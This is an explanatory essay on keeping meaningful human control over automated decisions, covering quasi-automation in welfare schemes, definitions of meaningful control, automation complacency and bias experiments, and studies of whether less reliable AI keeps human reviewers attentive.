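# Keeping human control over automated decisions

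## What does it mean for a person to control an automated decision?

Human oversight of automated decisions means that people supervise machines that make or recommend decisions, such as whether to pay a benefit, release a prisoner, interview a job applicant or brake a car. Psychologists began studying it in cockpits, ships and industrial control rooms, in a field they call human factors, and the same questions have since arisen in welfare offices, courts and hospitals. The central difficulty is that supervisors have little reason to keep checking a machine that is usually right, so an organisation can have a person formally in charge of a decision that nobody controls.

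For example, an officer might at first decide a claim for unemployment benefit by reading the file and calling the former employer. The agency then buys a program that reads the file and recommends payment or refusal. The officer still signs each decision, but starts from the program's recommendation. As claims increase, the agency lets the program pay or refuse them by itself, while the officer watches a screen for cases that look odd. A manager can truthfully say at every stage that a person oversees the decisions, even though by the last stage the officer knows almost nothing about any one claimant.

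*Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a briefing from the European Union's data protection supervisor (EDPS), describes two cases in which staff had formal authority over automated decisions but worked under conditions that discouraged them from using it. Between 2016 and 2019, Australia's Robodebt scheme compared tax records with the incomes that welfare recipients had reported, and mismatches often led to debt notices. Staff were formally responsible for reviewing the notices, but many approved them without a proper check because internal targets rewarded the number of notices over their accuracy. From 2014 to 2019, Poland's employment offices used an algorithm that sorted jobseekers into three categories, which determined how much help each would get. Advisers had the authority to override it, but they had excessive caseloads, too little training and no clear guidance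 on when to do so, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. The EDPS notes that some authors call such arrangements "quasi-automation". If a person accepts an output mainly because the system produced it, the decision is in effect automated, even if that person signs it off.

### Two accounts of meaningful control

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the political debate over autonomous weapons. *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* (Veluwenkamp, 2022) observes that people now use it in many other settings. Most governments in the weapons debate could agree that humans should keep control, but they had much more trouble saying what a human had to be able to do for that control to count as meaningful.

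*Algorithmic Decision-Making and the Control Problem* (Zerilli, Knott, Maclaurin and Gavaghan, 2019) defines a system as under meaningful human control when it behaves as its operators wish and they can correct or stop it in time to prevent the worst consequences if it does not. Control in this sense includes diagnosing and fixing faults, and planning for future ones. By this definition, the Polish adviser who spots a wrong category but is not allowed to change it lacks control. So does a claims officer who has the power to reverse a refusal but hears about it only after the claimant has been evicted.

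In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) start instead from the philosophy of moral responsibility and arrive at two necessary conditions. The first, which they call tracking, is that the system's behaviour must respond to the relevant human reasons and to the facts that bear on those reasons, so that it would have acted differently if either had been different. Their example is an image classifier that told wolves from huskies almost perfectly, but did so by responding to the snow in the background of the wolf photographs. It would have labelled a husky in snow as a wolf. A benefits program that refused claims from certain postcodes because past fraud happened to cluster there would have the same defect, however accurate it was overall.

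The other condition, tracing, requires at least one person among those who design or use the system to understand both what it can do and that other people may legitimately hold them responsible for its effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a weapon whose programmers know its limits but regard its use as the commanders' business, while the commanders accept responsibility for using it but overestimate what it can do. Nobody intends any misuse, but the condition is not met because no one has both kinds of understanding.

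For Zerilli and colleagues, the person in control is the operator, who needs to be able to act in time. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven think it can instead be a designer or legislator who acted years earlier and far from the event. They reject the view that a weapon is under control only if a human makes a new decision before each attack. They also accept that control does not guarantee good behaviour. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack is culpable precisely because the weapon is under the commander's control.

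The 2018 account is difficult to apply to Robodebt. If managers wanted volume and the scheme delivered it, the scheme responded to somebody's reasons. Whether those were the *relevant* reasons is a moral question, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven concede that people who accept their conditions can still disagree about it. The account is easier to apply to Indian ration shops that denied people food through Aadhaar, the national biometric identity system. Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, judge that this arrangement failed both conditions, because the system took no account of India's constitutional promise of food and nobody could point to a person who was really answerable when a shop turned someone away.

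The operator-centred definition is more useful for asking whether a supervisor can catch a machine's mistakes, since anyone can test it by showing the supervisor a wrong decision and seeing what happens. The philosophical account is better suited to questions of responsibility and to systems too fast for any operator to step in.

### In, on and over the loop

Officials and engineers usually describe the human role by its position relative to "the loop", the cycle in which a system takes in information, decides and acts. A person in the loop approves each decision before it takes effect. A person on the loop monitors the system as it acts and intervenes when something looks wrong. A person over the loop sets the system's objectives and reviews its results in aggregate. Darapaneni and colleagues divide the roles this way and identify a typical failure in each. People who approve decisions start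 rubber-stamping them when there are too many cases, people who monitor the system become less vigilant over time, and people who review aggregate results learn late of harm to individuals. If no person has any of these roles, the human is out of the loop.

Definitions of "on the loop" vary. The *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework* (2020), from Singapore's Personal Data Protection Commission, uses "over the loop" and "on the loop" for the same supervisory role, such as that of a driver who adjusts a satellite navigation route during the trip. The European Commission's 2019 ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI list in-the-loop, on-the-loop and "human-in-command" approaches. *Human Agency and Oversight*, an online guide that reproduces the guidelines' definitions, uses "on the loop" to cover both intervening while engineers are designing the system and monitoring it once it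 runs. Two agencies can therefore both promise a human on the loop and mean quite different jobs.

A bigger problem is that these labels describe a person's position in the process but not what the person can do there. The Robodebt staff, for example, were nominally in the loop. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven point out that someone in the loop may lack the information or the options to influence anything, as when their whole job is to press a button after a light comes on. In a 2012 report on robotic weapons, Human Rights Watch classed some weapons with a human on the loop as effectively out-of-the-loop weapons because the supervision was so limited.

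An organisation sometimes does better to admit that nobody checks its individual automated decisions. Grab, a ride-hailing company in one of the PDPC's case studies, makes more than 5,000 trip allocations a minute. It concluded that people could not review each one and that a poor match between driver and passenger does little harm, so it took humans out of the loop for that task and reviews the model's performance instead. A benefits agency might also make too many decisions for people to review individually, but it could not claim that a poor decision does little harm.

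### Why people get the task they do worst

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper about process plants and flight decks, gives the classic explanation of why a competent person with the authority to intervene may fail to do so. Bainbridge wrote that designers tend to see the human operator as unreliable and inefficient, so they automate whatever they can. The operator is left with the tasks they could not work out how to automate, which may be an arbitrary collection. The operator must also monitor the automatic system and take over when it fails. She argues that automation itself takes away what a person needs to do either.

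Taking over requires skill. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level smoothly and with few actions, while an inexperienced one overshoots and makes the process swing around the target. These skills fade without use, so an expert who has spent a long time watching an automatic plant may control it like a novice. This matters at takeover because something has usually gone wrong and the situation calls for unusual actions. The operator also needs to know what the process is currently doing. Bainbridge mentions that manual operators would come into the control room fifteen to thirty minutes before their shift to get a feel for it. Someone monitoring an automatic process who has to respond quickly to a failure does not have that time.

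She thought monitoring was no better, though it looks like the easier duty. Vigilance research since 1950 had found that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention on a display where very little happens for more than about half an hour. Automatic alarms can monitor the display instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarms stop working. Requiring operators to keep a written log is a traditional way to make them pay attention, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

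Monitoring would be difficult even if operators never got bored. The organisation installed the computer because it does the job better than the operator, taking more factors into account and working faster. The operator therefore cannot check in real time that it is following its rules correctly, and can only judge whether its decisions seem acceptable. But if human judgement was not good enough to make the decision, it is unclear what standard the operator could use to judge it. Bainbridge called this an impossible task. She saw a paradox in automation giving the operator a task that only someone already controlling the process directly could do. She also knew of a plant where operators would switch the process to manual during the night shift unless managers were present.

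Only part of this applies to the benefits office. The paper draws on earlier studies and reports no experiment of its own. Its examples are continuous processes that keep moving while the operator thinks, whereas a claimant's file can wait on a desk for an hour. The half-hour limit on attention comes from tasks where almost nothing happens, unlike a queue of files that each need a signature. The point about standards does apply, since an agency that buys a program because it detects fraud better than its officers is asking those same officers to notice when the program is wrong.

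Even so, "impossible" is too strong for many office decisions. An officer who is worse than the program on average can still catch some of its errors by knowing something that is not in the data, such as what the claimant said on the phone. The argument is strongest when the person and the program have exactly the same information.

### Four difficulties, of which one is trust

Drawing on Bainbridge and later research, Zerilli and colleagues describe four difficulties in monitoring an automated system. One is limited capacity, since the machine may be too fast or too complex for anyone to follow. In high-frequency trading, by the time a person has diagnosed a failure, many more trades may have gone through, some of them exploiting it. Another is limited attention. Inattentive drivers in a self-steering car are worse at anticipating a request to take the wheel, and they struggle with the sudden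 jump from almost no work to a great deal. A third is lost skill, where an expert becomes a novice again.

The remaining difficulty is misplaced trust, which Bainbridge discussed only briefly. As a system improves and the supervisor's job gets easier, the supervisor starts to assume that the system does not fail, and stops checking it. Researchers distinguish two forms of this misplaced trust.

Automation complacency means checking an automated system less than its error rate warrants. Roughly, a check is worth making when the chance of an error, multiplied by the harm it would do and the chance that the check would catch it, outweighs the time and effort of checking. An officer who seldom opens the files behind a program's decisions is almost certainly complacent if the program gets one refusal in fifty wrong, but probably not if it errs once in a million claims.

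Automation bias means relying on a system's output, or on its lack of a warning, over other available evidence. For example, an officer might refuse a claim because the program recommended refusal, even though a payslip on the desk shows that the claimant qualifies. Or the officer might approve a claim with clearly inconsistent dates because the program gave no warning. This differs from complacency, in which the officer would not have checked the payslip.

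Zerilli and colleagues argue that complacency starts with trust in the machine, even when it looks like a shortage of attention in people busy with other work. On their reading of the laboratory studies, people neglect an automated task in favour of their manual ones only when they believe the machine can be left alone, and they stop neglecting it when they think it unreliable. If overwork alone caused the neglect, lighter caseloads would fix it. But if the machine's good record causes it, every improvement to the machine makes people worse at supervising it, at least until errors become so rare that they hardly matter.

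Zerilli and colleagues use the term "control problem" for this tendency of people who supervise a reliable but imperfect system to become complacent, over-reliant or unduly deferential. They regard all four difficulties as aspects of it, but their paper deals mainly with trust. They hope that a remedy for one difficulty will ease some of the others. It may, but it won't necessarily. For example, thoroughly distrusting a neural network doesn't make an officer any better able to follow its calculations.

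Writers on superintelligent AI use "the control problem" for a different problem, which is how people could keep a system far more capable than themselves from acting against their wishes. The danger there comes from the goals and abilities the machine might have. The benefits program may be a simple scoring formula that has no goals and that anyone in the office could switch off, and the trouble is that nobody sees a reason to do so.

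Zerilli and colleagues say that the control problem cannot literally be solved. Experts succumb to it about as much as novices, and training mostly fails to help. Zerilli and colleagues know of nothing that acts directly on the human tendency to relax in front of a machine that is nearly always right. For high-stakes decisions, they instead recommend three ways to keep the officer from having to supervise a program that is good enough to be trusted but can still do serious harm. An organisation can use a less reliable system, which people will keep checking because they do not trust it. It can wait until a system performs better than a competent human, at which point a supervisor who approves everything does little damage. Or it can automate only the parts of the decision that the machine does almost perfectly, leaving people with real work on the rest. Zerilli and colleagues favour this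 last approach, which they combine with either of the other two.

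## Why do people stop checking a system that is usually right?

Accident investigators blamed complacency for aviation incidents long before anyone had measured it. NASA's manual for coding incident reports described it as self-satisfaction resting on an "unjustified assumption of satisfactory system state". In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) reported what they regarded as the first experimental evidence that complacency makes people miss things. In their experiment, 40 people flew four half-hour simulated flights on a personal computer while software monitored some of the gauges. People caught far fewer of the software's failures when its reliability stayed constant than when it kept changing, and the difference appeared after about 20 minutes.

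### The flight simulation

*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes what appears to be the main experiment, with 24 adults. Each person had three jobs on one screen. They used a joystick to keep a drifting target in the centre of a window, switched pumps on and off to hold two fuel tanks at a set level, and watched four gauges for faults. Sixteen times in every ten minutes, a gauge's pointer moved away from its normal position. Usually the software detected this, a red light came on and the pointer went back within four seconds. When the software missed the fault, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the person had ten seconds to spot the fault and press a key before it cleared itself.

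For a quarter of the participants, the software caught 14 of the 16 faults in every ten-minute block (87.5%). For another quarter, it caught nine (56.25%). For the other half, it alternated between these two levels from block to block. Everyone was told to concentrate on the target and the fuel because the software would watch the gauges, but also to catch any faults it missed because it was not completely reliable.

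The researchers expected the steady software to harm people's checking more. They drew on the psychologist Langer's idea that people form an attitude to a device when they first meet it, and that the attitude hardens if the device keeps behaving the same way. The results were consistent with this idea. The steady and changing groups did not differ significantly in the first ten minutes, but they did in every later block. After the fourth block, people with the changing software were catching more than 80% of its failures, while people with the steady software were still catching only a small share. The researchers switched the software off for the last 20 minutes. The steady group then improved, but still did not catch up.

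Several ordinary explanations don't fit the evidence. The two groups had been equally good at spotting faults when they did the whole job by hand, and the steady group was no slower to respond to the faults it did catch. In a separate experiment, Parasuraman and colleagues had people only monitor the gauges. These people caught the software's failures very efficiently, whether or not its reliability varied.

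The experiment showed that machines that perform consistently make people complacent, but it did not show that more reliable machines make them more so. People whose software caught 14 faults in 16 did not differ significantly from people whose software caught nine, which Parasuraman and colleagues found somewhat surprising. Each of these subgroups had only six people, so the test could easily have missed a real difference.

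A later replication, with 24 new participants and an eye tracker, did find a difference. People with steady, highly reliable software did worse than everyone else, while those with steady, unreliable software did about as well as people whose software's reliability kept changing. The replicators suspected that their procedure differed from the original in some detail they had been unable to obtain. To check whether people did badly just because failures were rare, they compared only the blocks in which the software caught 14 of 16 faults, so that everyone had the same two failures to find. The people with steady software still did much worse. Both experiments therefore found that people did worse with steady, highly reliable software than with software whose reliability changed, but they disagree about whether a lower, equally steady level of reliability would keep people alert. The next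 section describes an experiment with recruiters that bears more directly on that question.

The simulation also differs from most real supervision in important ways. Its software missed one fault in eight, which is very poor by the standards of an autopilot. Participants also had no way to learn from their mistakes. A fault they overlooked went away after ten seconds, and in the replication nobody told them they had missed it, so the software looked better to them than it was. Errors also go unnoticed in many real systems. If a benefits program wrongly refuses a claimant who never appeals, the officer can't distinguish that claimant from one the program rightly refused.

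Real systems also fail much less often than twice in ten minutes. In a 1996 experiment, Molloy and Parasuraman studied people watching for a single failure. Zerilli and colleagues cite this experiment to support their conclusion that people are very poor at monitoring for long periods.

### Experts, training and teams

Zerilli and colleagues doubt that professionals do better than laboratory volunteers. They cite *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey's review of research on complacency and automation bias. Complacency arises in both groups when people have several things to do at once and their manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention, and simple practice does not overcome it.

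Automation bias can lead people to miss a problem (an error of omission) or follow a wrong recommendation (an error of commission). Experts show it too, and training and instructions prevent neither form. Teams are also susceptible, so an agency that requires two officers to sign each refusal may not double its protection, since both may be relying on the same program.

These conclusions are about practice and instruction in general, but there is some evidence that people become less complacent if they experience an aid's failures during training.

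### Competing explanations

Perhaps attention simply runs down. Sharpe (2025), in *The Sustained Attention Paradox*, argues that perfect sustained attention is theoretically impossible for human beings, and not merely difficult. Young and Stanton, in *Attention and automation*, propose something slightly different: a person's capacity for attention shrinks when the work gets too easy, so an underworked operator has less of it available when something goes wrong. Both ideas make sense of a driver watching a car steer itself. They make poor sense of the flight simulation, where people did badly while juggling three tasks and did well when they had nothing to do but look at gauges. (The gauges were hardly a quiet display, though. In the main experiment a pointer moved out of place every 40 seconds or so.)

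Parasuraman and Manzey instead favour the view that people have limited attention and give it to the tasks they have to do themselves. This explains why complacency disappeared when the researchers took the other tasks away. The eye-tracking replication also supports this view. People with the steady, highly reliable software went longer between glances at the gauges, and longer gaps went with more missed failures (a correlation of −0.57 between gap length and detection).

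But if people had moved their attention from the gauges to the target and the fuel, we would expect them to have done better at those manual tasks. Neither the original experiment nor the replication found a significant difference between the groups on them. A few extra glances at a drifting target may not help much, or some of the saved attention may not have gone to any other task.

As the previous section explained, Zerilli and colleagues think that how closely people watch a system depends on how much they trust it. *Trust in automation* (2004), a review of research on how people come to rely on machines, gives a reason to expect this. When a system is too complex to understand completely, people use trust to decide how far to rely on it. In two studies reported in *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems*, Bailey and Scerbo (2007) found that as a system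 became more reliable, people trusted it more and monitored it less well.

The replication gives this account less support. Participants rated their trust after each session, and the ratings did not differ significantly between people with good software and people with bad software, though with so few participants the comparison had little chance of finding a difference. Nor did trust rise as the sessions went on. Those who trusted the software more did look at the gauges less often and miss more failures, but the correlations were moderate (0.34 with the length of the gaps between looks and −0.39 with detection). The people with the most reliable software had the least confidence in their own monitoring. They may have suspected that they were missing failures, because they knew the software was imperfect but saw it fail only rarely.

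Complacency can also arise without any belief about the machine. In *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* (2000), Farrell and Lewandowsky describe a computer model of an operator that learns from experience by adjusting the strength of the connections between simple units. The model reproduced both the decline in monitoring and the benefit of software whose reliability changes. This doesn't prove that people work the same way, because many different models can fit the same results. But it does mean that an officer could, out of habit, stop opening files because opening them has never led to anything, and still sincerely say that the program makes mistakes.

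These accounts are compatible, and each may be partly right. Competition for attention has the best experimental support, because the effect disappeared when people had no other tasks. The evidence that trust determines what people neglect is suggestive but weaker.

### Is it a mistake to check rarely?

All these accounts treat missed failures as a sign that something has gone wrong in the supervisor. Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected in 2000 that someone with several tasks has to divide their time between them, and will miss some failures even if they divide it as well as possible. In the flight simulation, each fault lasted 10 seconds. A person who looked at the gauges every 20 seconds would catch only about half of the software's failures, even if looking more often would have taken too much time from their other tasks. To prove complacency, a researcher has to show that people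 looked less often than they should have.

The same reasoning applies to the benefits office. Suppose that checking a file costs £10 of an officer's time, a wrong refusal does £2,000 of harm, and a check catches four wrong refusals in five. If the program gets one refusal in 50 wrong, each check prevents £32 of harm on average and is well worth making. If it gets one in 1,000 wrong, each check prevents £1.60 of harm on average, which is less than it costs. The break-even point is about one error in 160 refusals. When errors are rarer than that, an officer who approves refusals unread is using the agency's money sensibly, but will still look negligent if a wrong refusal reaches the newspapers.

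Aerossurance's *Complacency*, an article by an aviation consultancy, quotes Moray and Inagaki's complaint that the word "complacency" blames the operator when "so-called complacent behaviour may rather be the fault of poor systems design". The article also describes a team of British railway workers near Doncaster who had a near miss in May 2015 while walking back along a line with trains running. They had made the walk safely earlier that day and assumed it would be fine again, and all of them later agreed that complacency was a factor. Britain's rail accident investigators found "complacency and over familiarity" in 75% of the track-worker accidents and incidents they examined going back to 2005. Aerossurance wonders whether some of that reflects a convenient label. This is hard to rule out because investigators study the walks that ended badly.

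Bagheri and Jamieson tested the objection in *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*. They worked out the best way to divide attention in a flight simulation with one automated task, penalized departures from it, and applied this standard to previously reported results. In the model, the best strategy was the same however reliable the software was. People whose software was steadily and highly reliable did worse by this standard, so their missed failures can't be put down to optimal checking. But their monitoring became more efficient over time, when we would expect the reverse if a long run of good performance had gradually lulled them. Bagheri and Jamieson concluded that complacency did not explain the poor results.

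That conclusion depends on what complacency means. The model is evidence against complacency if the word means a gradual loss of attention. But if it means checking a system less than its error rate warrants, people can be complacent from the start and then partly correct themselves. The eye-tracking replication found a pattern of this kind, in which the gaps between glances grew over the first half-hour and then shrank.

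The finding that reliability doesn't change the best strategy probably does not apply to very reliable systems. Software is worth watching closely whether it misses one fault in eight or nearly half of them, but a program that errs once in a million claims is not.

Attention is tiring, and simulations of an animal that tires as it concentrates suggest that its best policy is to alternate between periods of high and low attention. An officer who skips checks saves their own effort, but the claimant bears the harm of a wrong refusal. Checking rarely can therefore be rational for the officer even when it is too little for everyone else. A calculation like the one above justifies the officer's behaviour only if it includes the claimant's losses.

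### The curve of complacency and danger

Zerilli and colleagues argue that complacency increases as a system becomes more reliable. The danger of that complacency also rises at first, but falls as the system approaches a threshold they describe as near-perfect, or better than human. They illustrate this argument with two curves that are not based on measured values.

Bailey and Scerbo's results support the rising curve for complacency, and so does the replication of the flight simulation, although the original experiment found no significant difference between its two steady levels of reliability. These studies tested only a handful of reliability levels on people watching simulated instruments, so they cannot establish the shape of the curve for welfare officers or judges.

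Danger falls as a system gets close to perfect, and this claim needs little evidence because it is mostly arithmetic. The expected harm from uncaught errors is the number of decisions, times the share the system gets wrong, times the share of those errors that the supervisor misses, times the harm each one does. Even if the supervisor misses every error, the total approaches zero as the system's error rate approaches zero, provided that the harm per error stays the same.

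The few errors that remain in an excellent system may be the worst ones. Zerilli and colleagues quote an engineer who observed that autopilots have become so sophisticated that they fail only in complex situations that their designers could not foresee and for which nobody can train the pilots.

The middle of the danger curve is the least certain part. For danger to increase as a system improves, the share of errors that supervisors miss has to grow faster than the number of errors falls. Suppose a program decides 10,000 claims. At 90% accuracy it makes 1,000 errors, and if wary officers catch 95% of them, 50 get through. At 98% accuracy it makes only 200 errors, but if the officers now catch only 20% of them, 160 get through, so the more accurate program does more harm. If the wary officers had caught only 80% of the original 1,000 errors, 200 would have got through, and the more accurate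 program would have been an improvement despite the officers' complacency.

The flight simulation shows roughly how demanding this condition is. In each block, the less reliable software left seven faults for the person to find, and the more reliable software left two. Someone who ignored the gauges completely would therefore miss only two faults with the more reliable software. It could do worse overall only if people using the less reliable software caught more than five of their seven. In the original experiment, both groups' detection rates stayed low, so the more reliable software probably let fewer faults through, even if it made people complacent.

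Zerilli and colleagues also acknowledge that their drawing does not show how much dependence would be healthy for an organisation, which they call the measurement problem. A system can also be "better than human" without being "near-perfect". On a task that people find very difficult, a program could be right four times in five and outperform every expert, yet still make many errors that a complacent supervisor could miss.

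### The opposite error

People also rely on machines too little. In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley distinguished misuse of automation (over-reliance) from disuse, where people neglect or reject a system that would have helped them. They found that trust, workload and risk affect whether people use automation, but individuals differ so much that it is hard to predict who will.

If an officer working alone decides 90% of claims correctly and the program decides 98% correctly, an officer who always ignores the program makes five times as many mistakes as one who always follows it. The officer who ignores it may think of this as exercising independent judgement. Zerilli and colleagues cite research finding that people are less averse to an algorithm when they can adjust its output, but that their adjustments tend to introduce errors.

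Experience with errors seems to be part of the cause. A single failure can considerably reduce an operator's trust in a system. *Type of automation failure* (2004), a thesis on automated decision aids, found that people often underestimated an aid's reliability, and that false alarms damaged their trust more than missed detections did. A false alarm interrupts people, while a miss may go unnoticed, so trust can depend more on how visible a system's errors are than on how much they matter. Officers could come to ignore a fraud detector that wrongly flags honest claimants, even when it is right, while continuing to rely on one that lets fraud through unnoticed.

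The thesis also found that older and younger adults relied on the aid to different degrees, even though they reported similar trust in it. It attributed the difference to how heavy they felt their workload was. An agency that asks its officers whether they trust the program may therefore learn little about how they use it.

Over-reliance and under-reliance can easily occur in the same office, or in the same person. Modern AI systems make this more likely because their abilities are uneven. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes leading systems that answer expert-level questions in mathematics and science but have trouble counting the objects in an image. An officer who has watched such a system summarise a complicated employment history well may trust it to count the payslips in a scanned file, which it does poorly. Another officer, who first saw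 it miscount the payslips, may refuse to use it for the employment history.

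## Does a less reliable system keep people attentive?

One of the three strategies that Zerilli and colleagues recommend is to use a plainly imperfect tool, so that nobody is tempted to let it run unsupervised. The tool has to add something the person lacks, such as patterns in a database too large for anyone to read, but the person still decides the whole question, including the part the tool addresses. Their clearest example is a program that predicts whether a prisoner would reoffend if released on parole. A judge has to answer the same question but cannot compare the prisoner with many thousands of earlier ones. Zerilli and colleagues liken the program to an expert witness, who assists the judge without taking over any part of the judgment.

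A weak tool can be worth having because two imperfect checks may catch more problems than one check alone. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) gives the example of a person who is 80% accurate at spotting hazards and an AI that is 60% accurate. If their mistakes are unrelated, both miss the same hazard only 8% of the time (0.2 × 0.4). The calculation also assumes that the person acts on whatever the AI flags, and it leaves out the downsides of false alarms. The mistakes of a judge and a risk program are unlikely to be completely unrelated, since a long list of prior arrests will affect both assessments.

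An organisation might use a weak tool because nothing better exists, or choose one over a better tool to keep staff alert. Zerilli and colleagues argue mainly for the first practice, which requires only that the tool be better than no tool. The second is harder to justify, because people using the weaker tool would have to outperform people using the better one. Some economists have argued that this can happen.

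### Why hold reliability back?

*The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) describes an organisation choosing among projects. An AI finds the best project for the organisation with probability E, and otherwise finds nothing. An employee can also search, and is more likely to succeed by working harder. But the employee will choose the project they like best, which is worth only a fraction α of the best one to the organisation. If the AI has the final say, the employee's work matters only when the AI finds nothing, so the employee works less as the AI improves. This fall in a person's effort when a machine supplies an answer is called effort crowd-out.

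In a simple version of the model, the employee succeeds with probability 1 − E, where E is the probability that the AI succeeds. If the best project is worth 1, the organisation can expect E + (1 − E)²α. With α at 0.8, that is 0.80 without AI and 0.69 with an AI that succeeds 37.5% of the time. The organisation breaks even when the AI succeeds 75% of the time, and below that it would do better with no AI.

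Athey and colleagues use the term "unreliable AI" for an AI that an organisation deliberately keeps below its technical potential. They also describe "antagonistic AI", for cases where the employee has the final say. The organisation biases this AI towards choices the employee dislikes, so that the employee works harder to avoid depending on it. Neither is worthwhile if the employee's goals are too far from the organisation's, or if the employee's effort hardly responds to the AI's quality.

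Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), applies similar reasoning to recruiters. In his model, a job candidate is either good or bad, and a machine gives the candidate a score between 0 and 1. A number *a* describes the machine's precision. At *a* = 1 the scores are random, and as *a* increases, good candidates' scores get closer to 1 and bad candidates' scores to 0. The recruiter knows how precise the machine is and uses the score to work out the chance that the candidate is good. The recruiter can either follow the score or examine the application, at a cost *C*. Examining it always reveals whether the candidate is good.

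Suppose that half of all candidates are good and that C is 0.2, meaning that an examination costs the recruiter a fifth of what a correct decision is worth. The recruiter then examines an application only if the chance that the candidate is good lies between 20% and 80%. The only mistakes come from trusting an extreme score that happens to be wrong. Let t be the score at which the chance is exactly 20%. It solves

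(t / (1 − t))^(a − 1) = C / (1 − C),

and the recruiter and machine together are right 1 − t^a of the time. A machine deciding alone, by accepting everyone who scores above one half, is right 1 − 0.5^a of the time.

| Precision (a) | Machine alone | Recruiter with machine, if examining is always right | Recruiter with machine, if examining is right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 100% | 90% |
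| 2 | 75% | 96% | 87% |
| 2.7 | 85% | 96% | 91% |
| 5 | 97% | 99% | 98% |

With a useless machine, the recruiter examines every application and never makes a mistake. At a = 2, the recruiter examines 60% of applications and gets 4% of all decisions wrong. At a = 5, the recruiter examines only about 6% of them, but the machine is so accurate that just over 1% of decisions are wrong. Joint accuracy therefore falls and then rises as the machine improves, with a low of about 95.6% when the machine alone is right roughly 80% of the time.

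This result depends heavily on the assumption that effort always produces the right answer. If effort does, no machine can do better than a random one, because a random one makes the recruiter examine everything. Dell'Acqua also uses the assumption to prove that underrating the machine never makes decisions worse, but he acknowledges that this would not hold if the machine could be more accurate than the person.

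The last column of the table assumes that an examination is right only 90% of the time and that the recruiter takes this into account. Joint accuracy still dips, but a very good machine now beats a useless one. Dell'Acqua says, correctly, that a more realistic model would produce such a J-shaped curve and that the basic tension would remain. But the practical advice can change. In this version, replacing an 85% machine with a 75% one reduces joint accuracy from 91% to 87%, which is worse than the recruiter would do without a machine.

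The model also measures success by accuracy alone, ignoring the effort that a good machine saves. If we subtract the effort spent on examinations in the original version, the value of each decision rises steadily with the machine's precision, from 0.80 at a = 1 to 0.84 at a = 2 and 0.98 at a = 5. *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) reports a similar result from a model in which workers can spend the effort they save on other projects. In that model, better AI always increases total output if workers judge its abilities correctly, but it can reduce output if they overrate it and withdraw too much effort. This suggests telling workers how good the AI is rather than making it worse. But a claimant whose file gets a worse decision doesn't benefit if the officer spends the saved effort on something else.

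### The recruiter experiment

Dell'Acqua tested his idea on 181 professional recruiters, whom he hired through a freelancing platform and paid a bonus for accuracy. Each reviewed 44 job applications and decided whether the candidate's mathematical ability was high enough for an interview. He built the applications from an international survey that had tested people's mathematics, so he knew the right answers. About a quarter of the recruiters worked without AI. The rest received AI recommendations that were right about 75% of the time, about 85% of the time, or almost always, and he told them in the instructions how accurate theirs would be. They did four applications without AI and eight for practice, with feedback on all twelve. The results come from the remaining 32 applications and from the 162 recruiters who passed an attention check.

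Recruiters without AI spent about 20 seconds on each application. Those with the 85% AI spent about the same time, and those with the 75% AI spent about ten seconds more. The groups did not differ significantly in how often they clicked to reveal more of an application. So the worse AI made recruiters slower than they would have been on their own, while the better AI did not make them noticeably lazier. Neither model predicts the slowdown, since in both of them people work hardest when the AI is useless. Perhaps the recruiters spent the extra time deciding whether to believe the AI.

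The effect on accuracy was much less clear. Recruiters were right 72.3% of the time with no AI, 74.4% with the 85% AI and 75.4% with the 75% AI. The difference between the two AI groups could easily be chance (p = 0.52). Dell'Acqua had also registered in advance a ten-point measure that accounted for recruiters' confidence in each decision. On this measure, recruiters averaged 7.08 without AI, about 7.16 with the 85% AI and about 7.37 with the 75% AI. The difference between the AI groups was borderline statistically significant (p = 0.06 or 0.05, depending on which recruiter characteristics he controlled for). The advantage of the 75% AI came mostly from experienced recruiters.

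Popular accounts make the result sound more dramatic. Recruiters with high-quality AI made slightly better decisions than those with no AI, although the improvement was too small to be statistically significant. But Ethan Mollick writes in *Co-Intelligence* that they made worse decisions, in a passage quoted by Collins (2024) in *Human-AI collaboration*.

Dell'Acqua also found that recruiters followed the 85% AI about 74% of the time and the 75% AI about 53% of the time. Combining these rates with the accuracy figures gives a rough estimate of how often they were right to override it. Recruiters with the 85% AI corrected about half of its mistakes but overrode about a fifth of its correct recommendations. Those with the 75% AI corrected nearly all of its mistakes but overrode almost a third of its correct recommendations, so the gains and losses cancelled out. These estimates deserve some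 caution, because correcting nearly all of the mistakes is surprisingly good for people who got 72% right on their own. If the estimates are roughly right, recruiters with the worse AI were both more willing to disagree with it and better at choosing when to. About half of their overrides were correct, compared with about 30% for recruiters with the 85% AI, although the worse AI also made more mistakes for them to find.

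Collins's main objection is that the 85% AI would have done far better without the recruiters, who lowered its accuracy by more than ten percentage points. The recruiters with the 75% AI only matched what it would have achieved alone. He concludes that organisations should remove people from simple prediction tasks like this one rather than worry about keeping them attentive. *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025), an experiment about how people wish to appear to others, found a similar loss of accuracy when some participants replaced recommendations they knew to be 85% accurate with their own answers, which were right only about 25% of the time.

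The objection is strong for tasks where the machine's accuracy has been measured and the person has nothing to add. Dell'Acqua's recruiters judged one measurable ability from a few facts on a screen. But a parole judge hears from the prisoner and has to weigh matters that a prediction of reoffending leaves out, so we can't tell from the program's accuracy how good the decision would be without the judge.

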